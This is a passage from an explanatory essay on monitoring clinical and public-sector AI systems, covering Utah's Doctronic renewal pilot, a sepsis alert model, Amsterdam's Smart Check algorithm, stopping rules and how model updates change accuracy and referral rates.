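The 91% is weak evidence of accuracy because the physicians worked with Doctronic and were checking the AI's recommendations, so automation bias could have raised the figure. Fierce Healthcare also reports that a first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, but this is an even looser measure because approval by either physician was enough. The state has begun an independent review.

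In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason won't apply in the later phases, when physicians no longer review every one. The Department of Commerce says the AI must show "consistent safety" before the pilot advances to the next phase, but its letter doesn't include a numerical threshold. Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in the first phase. The state has since approved three more health AI pilots, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

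The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, and lets either side end the pilot at any time. The required monthly figures don't include how often the AI gives the same patient different answers, which the company could measure by running each request twice. Patients who want a renewal may have a reason to look for such contradictions, since they can change their responses and try again. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the same office reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but said outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users try to trick the system.

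### Two systems that were stopped

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused a model that warned nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after they complained of too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts across the 24 hospitals rose from 953 to 1,363 a day after Covid-19 patients began to arrive, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

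The extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the alerts were. Still, pausing the alerts was reasonable if nurses no longer had time to act on them.

The model's more basic problem was poor accuracy. When Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, its AUC was 0.63, while its developer, Epic, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Those records predate the pandemic, so the hospital could have found the problem before its nurses complained.

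Amsterdam scrapped an algorithm called Smart Check because it treated people unequally. The algorithm helped staff decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate, and the city tried it from April to August 2023, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The city had already revised it after tests revealed bias, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. An organisation that owes people equal treatment therefore has to keep measuring whether a system treats them equally after releasing it.

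### Stopping rules

Before a hospital starts using the model, it should decide what would make it stop. Otherwise, people who have invested in the model may explain away bad results, and critics may demand that the hospital drop it after one tragic case.

According to the harm calculation, and leaving staff time aside, the audit in the example does more harm than the staff would if it misses 17 or more emergencies per 1,000 patients and its needless referrals stay the same. But if the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and the true rate is still 12 misses per 1,000, chance alone will produce 17 or more misses in about one month in ten. The hospital could investigate if there are 17 misses in a month and return the decisions to its staff if there are 22, since chance would produce 22 or more in fewer than one month in 100.

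Missed emergencies can take weeks to discover, whereas consistency checks give results the same day. Suppose the hospital runs 300 of each week's cases through the model twice, and the decision normally changes in 24 of them. If the hospital stops the model whenever at least 34 decisions change, it has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Raising the limit to 39 lowers that chance to about 9%, and the check will still detect a doubling of the disagreement rate in the first week more than 90% of the time.

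The hospital should investigate a large fall in disagreement too. The model may have improved, or it may have started to make consistently the errors that it used to make only sometimes. If the errors have become consistent, the audit would flag fewer cases and appear to be going well while missing more errors.

Besides checking new cases, the hospital can run a fixed set of test cases every week. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* proposes using such a set to detect unannounced changes, and compares it to the control samples that laboratories run. If the model's answers to the fixed cases change, the model or its set-up has probably changed. If only the results on new cases change, the cause is more likely a change in the patients or in how staff enter their details.

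Finally, someone on duty needs the authority to switch the model off, and the staff need enough practice to take over.

### When the model changes

A new version of a model can be more accurate yet do more harm. Suppose an update reduces the triage model's errors from 80 to 70 but increases the missed emergencies among them from 20 to 25. The harm rises from 460 to 545.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested how much an update can change a model's accuracy on individual questions while its average accuracy stays stable. He tested two small models, each in two versions, on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. He then counted the questions on which the share of right answers changed between versions by more than his estimate of random variation.

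| Update | Accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

With only ten runs per version, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. But among the Llama questions that changed, 71% gained or lost at least four right answers out of ten. The new versions of Llama and Qwen both improved overall, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law. Similarly, a triage model could get better at most complaints but worse at chest pain.

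Testing each version once is a poor way to find these changes. For the Llama update, a single run missed 42% of them, and a quarter of the changes it found were probably noise. Cacioli calculates that three runs per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

These models are small and were wrong more often than right, so a leading model would probably change less. But a newer version isn't always better among larger models either. In Farajiamiri and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got 142 of 169 radiology questions right and the newer GPT-5.2 got 134. That gap could easily be chance, and when both models received the same reference material, each got 147 right. A hospital that changes its model should therefore test the new one with the documents and instructions it will have in use.

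An update can also change when a model refers decisions to a person. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reports an experiment in which three Claude models analysed research studies and could refer a decision to a person. When the instructions didn't specify which of two analyses took priority, the smallest model referred the decision in 35 of 200 studies where the choice mattered, the middle one in 241 of 300 and the largest in 198 of 200. If a hospital used its model to choose which cases doctors review, replacing the model could increase the number of reviews several times over or eliminate most of them.

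Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared several possible warning signs that an update had made a particular decision worse, and found that none worked for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 for identifying errors that the old model hadn't made, but only if the researchers already knew which of the old answers were right. A hospital wouldn't know this for new patients, and without it the AUC was 0.59 to 0.63. The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, which produced a clear gain in only one of the three examples they discuss.

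A hospital may not know that its model has changed. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved differently. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends recording the exact version and retesting performance after any substantial update.

The hospital has to repeat its accuracy test and consistency checks after an update, as it does after a repair. It also has to retest its doctors on flagged cases, since the new model may make inconsistent decisions about different patients than the old one did. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version running until the new one has passed a silent trial.
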